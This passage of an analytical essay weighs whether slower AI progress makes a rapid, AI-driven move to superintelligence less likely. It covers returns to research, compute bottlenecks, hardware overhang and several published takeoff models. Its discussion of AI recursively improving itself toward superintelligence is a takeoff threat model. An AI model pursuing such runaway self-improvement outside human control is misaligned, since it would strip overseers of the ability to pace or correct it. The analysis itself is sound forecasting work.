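Forethought collected estimates of r from several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Most of these measure only efficiency at a fixed task, so Forethought raised its estimate by perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run and perhaps another factor of two for entirely new abilities. This gave an r of roughly 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered the range to about 0.5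 to 2, because companies had made all of this progress while their computing power was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. These adjustments are guesses, and they affect the result as much as the data do.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence inconclusive but says an r above 1 is plausible enough that people should prepare for it. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching humans at every task.

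Even a perfect measurement would describe only current returns. Ord shows that whether growth runs away depends on the returns over the whole range AI has yet to cover, so a low value in one stretch can be offset by a high value in another. He treats an r above 1 today as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also want to know whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far the generation time can shrink.

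### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model, in which 49% of runs produced a software explosion, has two kinds of returns instead of one. Most earlier models measure research in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

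Tadepalli therefore distinguishes capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. Computing power here means only the chips that run the automated researchers. Research requires all of its tasks, so doing more of one doesn't make up for doing too little of another.

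If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computing power to do its share of the work, but people still have to do the rest. The model keeps the number of people fixed, so they eventually limit the pace. If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. The slower of the two kinds of improvement eventually determines the speed of progress, so an explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

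Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks to test AI on. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully 50% of the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power accounts for the rest. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

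At these central values, the growth of time horizons could slow to one doubling every 15 months, less than a third of its recent pace, before capability progress became too slow for an explosion. Efficiency progress would become too slow if its pace fell by only about 6%. So if the growth of time horizons fell by half, a forecaster would have good reason to expect automation later but, in this model, little reason to expect a weaker loop.

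Because the central values are very uncertain, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of runs. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7% both fell short. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, while the other five inputs together accounted for 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

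Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a software explosion. It is the share of runs in which one occurred, and that share depends on input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. The evidence on efficiency is especially thin. Tadepalli combined four estimates:

- After a correction for cheaper hardware, the cost of running open models at a fixed level on graduate science questions fell 3.2-fold a year.
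- The computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months.
- The computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 9 months.
- When researchers retrained old models with and without particular innovations, they found that the gains that didn't depend on the size of the training run came to only about 2.6-fold over eleven years.

Expressed as growth rates, the first estimate is 1.17 and the last is 0.09. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first, because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it, and divides the other half equally among the rest. If the last estimate were right, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and a software explosion would have no prospect of happening. How much weight the last estimate deserves depends on the dispute over algorithms that help only in large training runs, and that dispute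 matters more when hardware is fixed.

The model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. People always do some share of the research in the model, however small. AI with better research taste than any human counts only as an efficiency gain, although other forecasts of a rapid takeoff rely heavily on such AI. Among the omitted factors that would make an explosion less likely, the most important is researchers' need for computing power to run experiments.

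### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A company that automated its research would soon have far more researchers, but no more chips to test their ideas on. In the Greenblatt formula, research labor has an exponent of 0.55. If hardware is fixed, only the labor term grows after automation, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(0.55−β), and an explosion requires an r above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The r of 1.22 in the worked example would be too low.

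Measuring r also becomes harder, because the growth of research compute now counts as an input. Tadepalli cites one estimate of 1.15 a year for the combined growth of staff and experiment compute. Dividing the efficiency growth of 0.92 by this gives an r of 0.8 instead of 1.07.

Better software might solve the problem by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number they can run, and the threshold returns to 1. If they need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, better software helps much less, because the company will use the same efficiency gains to make those runs more ambitious.

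Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives a condition for an explosion that depends on whether σ is above, equal to or below 1. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r is higher, as in the Greenblatt formula. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually caps useful research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

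To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using much more of it per researcher, this suggests that the two are good substitutes. Measured this way, σ is 2.58. But the companies' largest models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of those models became more expensive relative to pay. When Whitfill and Wu count these experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

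The data are too weak to choose between these answers, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also insecure, because it drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

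Forethought lists several ways automated researchers could get more out of the same chips. They could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods such as prompting that need little computation. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that took less than a thousandth of the computation to train. But a fixed advantage would not change the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can always extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number still doesn't grow. To sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

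But a shortage of experiments might not stop the loop immediately. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI argues that if the two inputs complement each other, software can accelerate only until computing power becomes the bottleneck. How much software improves before then, in factors of ten, depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other, and Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of that strength. A few factors of ten might be enough to reach superintelligence.

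Sceptics also cite the historical record. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, argues that progress is "too correlated with increased compute" to become a self-fulfilling loop. It adds that much of AI research consists of looking through data and following hunches, which AI is bad at. A commenter replied that *AI 2027* expects its largest speedups only after AI has become better than people at all of AI research, including following hunches. The correlation is weak evidence because companies increased their staff and computing power at the same time.

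This dispute affects how a forecaster should interpret a shortage of chips. If researchers can substitute for computing power, a shortage delays the automation of AI research but matters much less afterwards. If they can't, it will also slow down the automated researchers. A shortage of human researchers, by contrast, ends once their work is automated.

### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

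The best-known philosophical case against an intelligence explosion rests on diminishing returns to research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by putting in far more labor and money. Thorstad argues that automated researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

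Forethought agrees that ideas get harder to find, but replies that this doesn't settle whether r is above 1. In its simplest example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

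By this standard, Thorstad's chip example supports the other side. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, which is an r of about 5. Forethought estimates that r for hardware is between 5 and 7. So research productivity can fall 18-fold while r stays far above 1. This doesn't show that software has such high returns, and chips also need factories, which researchers can't speed up at will.

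Thorstad's argument is stronger when he questions how long high returns can last. Even a slow decline becomes large if it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. His example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. The growth rate fell instead. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what software can do on fixed hardware.

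The disagreement is therefore about how far that limit lies above the first AI that can automate research. Thorstad thinks that some algorithms may already be close to the best achievable after decades of work. Forethought expects a lot of room for improvement, because humans were only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason to think they are near the maximum. Training an AI also takes far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, so training could become much more efficient. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly predicts that returns will drop near the theoretical limit but stay high for a while if AI starts far below it, though none of these arguments shows where the limit is.

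Thorstad's other objections are weaker against a software explosion. Some concern physical limits on hardware, such as overheating circuits and transistors not much wider than an atom, but a software explosion needs no new hardware. He also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm became instantaneous and the remaining tenth did not change, the algorithm would be only ten times as fast. This limit is why Tadepalli's model requires capability to keep improving. But a tenfold speedup of AI research would still fit two decades of progress into two years.

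He also objects that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess programs. Ord replies that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of winning. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially. So we can't tell from the data whether progress is linear or exponential without a reason to prefer one scale.

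Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than a rapid move to superintelligence requires. He rejects the hypothesis that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence is much closer to the human range. A feedback loop could carry AI past that threshold within two years and then fizzle out for the reasons Thorstad gives.

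## Would a later start make the last stage slower or faster?

Slower progress makes a rapid move to superintelligence less likely ever to happen only if takeoffs that start later tend to be slower. If later takeoffs are just as fast as earlier ones, slower progress only postpones the move. If they tend to be faster, a forecaster who learns that progress is slow should expect a later but faster takeoff.

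The starting date could matter because conditions change during the wait. For example, chips might accumulate, or their supply might stop growing. The date could also matter as evidence. If AI still can't do its own research in 2045, we will have learned something about how hard that research is, even if nothing else has changed.

### Why a late takeoff might be slow

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on when work on AI risk would do the most good, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It predicts that a takeoff in 2027 would be very rapid and driven largely by software improvements. It predicts a slower takeoff in 2035 and a still slower one in 2045, perhaps slow enough for people to make substantial use of human-level AI workers along the way.

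If returns to research are low, meaning that each small improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AI will take longer to automate research. It will also take longer to get from there to superintelligence, because low returns weaken the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

Forethought also expects that a late intelligence explosion is more likely than an early one to depend mainly on chip production. AI can improve software, improve chip designs, or increase the number of chips that factories produce. New software can be in use within weeks, while a new factory takes years, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster kinds of improvement earlier.

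This second argument works by elimination. If better software were enough for an explosion, the explosion would come soon after AI learned to do software research, so one that still hadn't come years later would have to wait for factories. But the argument is weaker if the delay happens because AI can't do software research at all, since nobody would have been able to start the software loop. Ten years without an explosion would be strong evidence of a weak loop if AI had done most of the research in that time, but much weaker evidence if AI couldn't do the research.

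Cotra also connects slow takeoffs with long timelines, in a footnote to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She contrasts two views of what happens after AI automates science. On the fast view, AI research done by AI leads to unfathomably superhuman AI within months. On the slow view, this feedback loop doesn't start until AI has also automated the physical industry it depends on, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. A late takeoff that depended on automating industry could therefore take longer than the two-year limit for a rapid move and still be extremely fast by historical standards.

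### What happens in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to simulate timelines and takeoff together. It places all the milestones on one scale of effective compute and calculates how fast a leading company moves along it. Slightly simplified, the central relations are:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

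growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(−β) × research effort

Experiment throughput is how fast a company can build and run experiments. It depends on coding labor and computing power, and neither can easily replace the other. The builders originally assumed that the best researcher in a thousand has enough research taste to get 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

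Before the AC, AI takes over more and more coding, which raises experiment throughput. After it, better coding helps less and less because the experiments still need chips. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, which improves as effective compute grows. At the SAR, AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. TED-AI and ASI are further up the scale, but the builders could estimate only very roughly where.

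Whether the loop can sustain itself on taste alone depends on how fast taste improves. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, and hardware and coding stay fixed, then

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m−β)

so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. Lifland's median values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β. With these, each doubling of the speed of research takes about 20% longer than the last. But the values are very uncertain, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster.

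Early starts and strong loops tend to go together in this model. In 17% of all simulations, the loop is at least as strong as the one the group had assumed for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the last. The share is 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The builders partly assumed this result by specifying that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Some other inputs also determine how much automation helps both before and after full automation. These choices are reasonable, but they mean the correlation is not independent evidence.

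Hardware provides another link. A reader experimented with the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of AI's time horizon is than the one before. A fairly small change raised the time from AC to ASI from 2.7 years to more than four. This was puzzling, because the model uses time horizons only to work out when the AC arrives. Brendan Halstead, one of the builders, then delayed the AC to about the start of 2040 in two different ways:

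| What Halstead changed | AC | ASI | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later doublings of the time horizon are harder | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| The time horizon doubles more slowly from the start | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |

The takeoff took equally long in both cases, so its start date seemed to be what mattered. Halstead attributes this to the model's supply of computing power, which grows more slowly by then, so the company takes longer to make the same progress. He thinks a difference in how AI takes over coding tasks might also contribute, but probably less.

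The setting that the reader changed is one of the least certain in the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this setting can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since given most weight to a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. This makes the date of the AC less sensitive to the setting but doesn't change how a late-starting takeoff unfolds.

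The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the design and production of chips, which would matter most in a late takeoff. Halstead thinks this speedup would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he corrects for it by capping the time from AC to TED-AI in each simulation, with the cap chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This shortens an eight-year stretch to 5.75 years on average, but a three-year stretch only to 2.75. Late starts produce more of the long stretches, so the correction removes much of their disadvantage. However late the AC arrives, at least a quarter of his simulations go from AC to TED-AI within two years.

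Lifland made a similar correction at the end of 2025. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from AC to ASI in under three years, and he raised it to 60%, largely because of hardware and the automation of the wider economy. Some corrections go the other way. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made very fast takeoffs less likely by adding the time needed to retrain AI whenever researchers find a better algorithm.

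Forecasters can learn about the loop before the AC arrives, because AI's effect on research before then is a clue to its effect afterwards. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, which they had thought very unlikely so soon. This estimate led them to expect a SAR in 2027 and to put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If both arrived by then, they would be at most a year apart. If AI's contribution had turned out much smaller than expected, the same reasoning would have pointed to a later start and a slower takeoff.

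### Two ways for AI to be late

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, shows that the relationship can also go the other way. The model starts from the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It then accounts for how AI that can do only some of those tasks would speed up research.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" meant that companies could profitably make the switch within a year. His best guess was that training the full AI would take about 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. He also worked out what would follow if 10³¹ were enough:

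| Time from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks | Training takes 10³⁶ operations | Training takes 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

If AI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is faster. One reason is that if automating all cognitive tasks takes less compute, there is less room for a large gap between that amount and the compute needed to automate 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was that automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold, which would close the gap in two to six years.

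An early takeoff also has more unused resources to draw on. A company can increase its training compute very quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Davidson's takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on this. If AI is hard to build, companies may have already made most of that increase before AI can do even a fifth of the tasks. Chip technology may also be nearer its limits by then.

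Suppose full automation is equally hard in every case, but AI becomes useful at different points along the way. If it becomes useful early, it speeds up much of the remaining work, so full automation comes sooner, after a long and gradual takeoff. If AI is of little use until it can almost fully automate the work, people do most of the development without its help, so full automation comes later and more suddenly. Davidson found that a takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years.

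That result is easy to reproduce. In his model, help from AI makes this stretch about 2.5 times as fast, so two years of progress with help would take five years without it. If AI starts helping only after that progress has been made, the takeoff is two years shorter but the period before it is five years longer, so full automation comes three years later.

In Davidson's model, a later start makes the last stage slower if AI development is harder throughout, but faster if AI only becomes useful for research once it can do nearly all of it. The second possibility already looks unlikely for the current kind of AI, which is speeding up research at Anthropic long before it can do all of it.

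Davidson warned that his probabilities were not robust, and computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. His measure also stops at full automation, which is roughly where takeoff, in the sense used here, begins. He guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. If he is right, the move to superintelligence would be rapid even after a late start.

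### Chips waiting for an algorithm

The best-known reason to expect a late takeoff to be fast is compute overhang, hardware that accumulates before anyone has the algorithms to exploit it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that a slow takeoff is easier to make safe, and more likely if AGI comes soon, because the overhang would be smaller.

Critics doubted that OpenAI was acting on this. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in 2024 that Altman was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would make any overhang larger. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's strategy, but Altman could still be right about the overhang.

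An overhang could be large. Suppose a crucial algorithm arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and computing power grows by 50% a year in between, the rate that 80,000 Hours's figures imply for the years after 2028. Computing power would then be about 58 times as great when the algorithm arrived. In the Greenblatt formula, 58 times as much research compute makes software progress about six times as fast. If the chips also ran 58 times as many automated researchers, progress would be 58 times as fast. Both estimates assume that the new algorithm is as easy to improve in 2040 as it would have been in 2030.

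More chips might also shorten the wait for each new model. A training run that needs a fixed amount of computation takes about a tenth of the time if the company can spread the work over ten times as many chips. This would shorten Ord's generation time, the time from one AI to its improved successor.

The AI Futures Model also has far more chips in 2040 than in 2030, yet its late takeoffs are slower, because hardware helps AI reach the point where it can automate coding. If AI reaches that point in 2040 because companies spent ten years adding chips, it needs those chips, and further progress depends on how fast their number grows. An overhang exists only if something other than hardware was missing, so that AI has chips to spare when it becomes able to automate coding.

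Kokotajlo has another reason to suspect that late takeoffs would be extremely fast. He thinks the first methods to cross the threshold after a long delay would rely on brute force, using computing power inefficiently. AI might then find many ways to do the same thing with less computing power, and it could find them without new hardware. But companies may have resorted to brute force because better algorithms are very hard to find, in which case AI would struggle to find them too.

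Companies might also use up spare hardware before AI reaches the threshold. Davidson calculated that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing AI. Companies could use those chips to get better results from weaker AI, such as by letting it reason step by step, which has since become standard, or by picking the best of many answers. He thought this could easily bring AGI forward by about five years. The more such uses companies find, the shorter the delay and the less spare hardware is left for a sudden takeoff.

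A hardware overhang also requires continued spending on chips. If AI stops improving and investors lose interest, the stock of hardware will stop growing and then shrink as old chips wear out or become too inefficient to run. An overhang builds up only if AI earns enough to pay for ever more hardware but isn't good enough to do its own research. That is quite possible, since AI companies could earn a great deal from products that still need human supervision.

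### If language models stall

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes a much more sudden takeoff in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects language models to stall before they reach superintelligence, and a different kind of algorithm, one that learns more like the brain does, to get there. He thinks that once this algorithm does anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0–30 person-years of research away. A team of a hundred could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months, even without help from AI.

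Byrnes also expects the new algorithm to need far less computing power than language models do. If so, the world already has more than enough. If each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalent chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1% of them could do 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used less computation than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

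A further delay would therefore make little difference to the speed of this takeoff, which would be very fast whether it happened in 2028 or 2045. But the longer language models go without automating AI research, the stronger the evidence that they have stalled and that some other kind of algorithm will automate it.

How much this clue should change a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster already thought Byrnes's scenario was. Suppose automated research has a 75% chance of arriving by 2032 if language models are the route to it, and a 10% chance if a new algorithm is necessary. Suppose also that a rapid move follows 90% of the time with a new algorithm. With language models, it follows 40% of the time if automated research arrives by 2032 and 20% of the time if it arrives later.

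| Chance of a rapid move (all numbers invented) | New algorithm starts at 20% | New algorithm starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates research by 2032 | 42% | 40% |
| AI automates research after 2032 | 53% | 31% |

Both forecasters think a delay makes language models less likely to produce a rapid takeoff. But after a delay, the forecaster who initially put 20% on a new algorithm should raise their overall chance of a rapid takeoff, while the one who put 5% on it should lower theirs. Much of the disagreement about late takeoffs may come from this starting probability.

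Davidson tentatively put about 6% on something similar, a substantial jump in AI progress around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate all at once. Byrnes would presumably give a far higher probability. Recent evidence slightly favors Davidson, because language models have not stalled.

Even if language models stall, the next kind of algorithm might not arrive suddenly, because new methods often work badly at first. If an early version were at all useful, companies would sell it, rivals would copy it, and each improved version would take up more of the available hardware. By the time the algorithm could do AI research, there might be little spare hardware left. A sudden advance is more plausible if only a few people are working on the right idea, or if it hardly works until it is almost complete.

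The number of competitors also affects how quickly the discoverer could scale up. A company that held half of the world's computing power could move its chips to the new algorithm almost at once, while a small laboratory would have to buy or rent chips that other companies were already using. If a dozen companies made the discovery at about the same time, each would have only part of the hardware for its experiments, and the fastest would probably progress more slowly than one company with all of it.

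### Which delays slow the takeoff too

Low returns to research are the clearest reason to expect a slow takeoff after a delay, because waiting does not make ideas easier to find.

A shortage of chips would also make the last stage slower, though this is less certain. It delays automation, and the automated researchers' computing power then grows more slowly, as in the AI Futures simulations that start in 2040. The last stage slows more if extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments, and less if AI soon learns to speed up chip production.

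A shortage of human researchers would end when AI took over their work, so if chip production kept growing in the meantime, the takeoff could be somewhat faster than it would have been earlier. After a financial crash, the takeoff would probably be about as fast as before. A crash doesn't make ideas harder to find, but it doesn't build up an overhang either, because companies stop buying chips when they cut back on research.

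If AI needs more capability to automate research than forecasters assumed, the last stage will likely be slower, as long as superintelligence is also further away than they assumed. If only this step is harder, AI will be closer to superintelligence by the time it can automate research, and the last stage could be shorter.

The best reason to expect a fast takeoff after a delay is that the delay was caused by a missing idea, if that idea then arrives suddenly and works on existing hardware. A deliberate pause could have a similar effect if governments stopped companies from training more capable AI but let them keep buying chips. If the pause also limited chip production, much less hardware would be available when it ended.

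## How much of the doubt comes from slow progress, and how much from other obstacles?

Slow progress is only one of several reasons to doubt that a rapid move to superintelligence will begin by 2030. We can roughly compare these reasons by multiplying the automation, feedback and no-halt factors, then treating each factor in turn as certain. The more this raises the forecast, the more that factor contributes to the doubt.

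| All numbers invented | Automation at 0.6 | Automation at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (feedback 0.5, no halt 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| If automation by 2030 were certain | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| If strong feedback were certain | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| If it were certain that nobody would halt the process | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With automation at 0.6, slow progress is the second-largest source of doubt, not far behind weak feedback, but with automation at 0.9 it is the smallest. The 0.9 figure fits late 2026 better. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that below 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

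Progress could also be slow after automation, because weak returns to research would lower the feedback factor. But that factor could be low even if AI research kept accelerating.

### From automated research to superintelligence

In the AI Futures Model, a company that keeps increasing its effective compute reaches the SAR, TED-AI and ASI in turn, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings superintelligence closer. Lifland and colleagues could therefore take METR's findings about Anthropic as evidence that TED-AI is near too.

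Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption. They think something outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, will delay the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR investigated only how far AI had automated AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the mind of someone who already expected AI to hit a ceiling before superintelligence. Tadepalli finds such a ceiling plausible but hasn't studied it enough to argue for it.

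Reed (2026) argues for slow progress in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise. It could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was nowhere near able to work as a lawyer and still lost at tic-tac-toe. Companies now supply much of the practice by building environments, which are tasks that AI attempts during reinforcement learning. At Mechanize, one such company, an engineer spends about a week on an environment to correct a single failure. If AI has to learn skills piece by piece like this, automating AI research won't quickly produce all the other skills.

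Coding was an easy case because the internet is full of code and writing code is most of the task. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.

Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing practice, because an AI can't tell whether it has improved at a job without some contact with the real work. Even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Other information, such as what customers will want from a new product, doesn't exist until the customers have chosen. So an AI confined to a data center would get better at its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects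 it to come only after companies have put AI to work throughout the economy.

The AI Futures Project had answered a similar argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in 2025. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group attributes the difference to data efficiency and sees no reason why future AI should need more data than a person does. It adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a data-efficient AI could learn a lot from them.

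The way people learn jobs is a problem for Reed's argument. New employees have usually seen no record of how to do their job, yet they learn it within months by doing it. An AI that learned as fast would need access to workplaces more than it would need an archive of past work, and its copies could pool what they learned. The test for TED-AI even allows three months of preparation. Reed replies that automated researchers couldn't develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems the weakest step in his argument, because customers bring AI companies real problems every day. But as Reed points out, those customers also have to agree to share the data.

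But some experience can't be hurried. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to become competent at a senior level. A law partner relies partly on having lived through conflicts and business cycles, and running more copies of an AI wouldn't give it experience of a recession that hasn't happened yet. The definition of ASI allows for a few slow jobs, but if half of all jobs had a lag of five years, the move to ASI could not be rapid. Nobody has measured how the lags vary across jobs.

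If missing experience is the main obstacle, slower AI research could shorten the time between AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent. Suppose AI first needs six years of work in other fields, starting in 2024. If it automates its own research in 2027, it will still need three more years of that work, but if it does so in 2030, it will need none. Superintelligence would then arrive little later on the slower path, and the final stage would be more sudden.

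### A slowdown that people choose

Lifland and colleagues' forecast extrapolates technical trends, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Those trends can't be used to predict what a government will do, so the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues hope this assumption is wrong. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR, which means making sure it has the goals its developers intend.

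Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and that a SAR has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 if the slowdown happens and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that a SAR arrives is then 45%. In almost half of the cases where no SAR arrives, somebody has slowed development on purpose.

Forecasters should treat obstacles such as a ban on large training runs differently from technical disappointments. Repeated experimental failures are a reason to lower both the automation factor and the feedback factor. A ban isn't evidence that the research is hard, and it may even suggest that well-informed people think automation is near, since there is little reason to restrain a technology that isn't working. A government can also reverse a ban, but it can't simply reverse a slowdown that happens because ideas are hard to find.

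Outsiders may not be able to tell slow progress from other obstacles at first. According to an Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule. If companies keep their best models to themselves, public models could improve slowly while internal research continues at full speed.

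Calls for a slowdown multiplied in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

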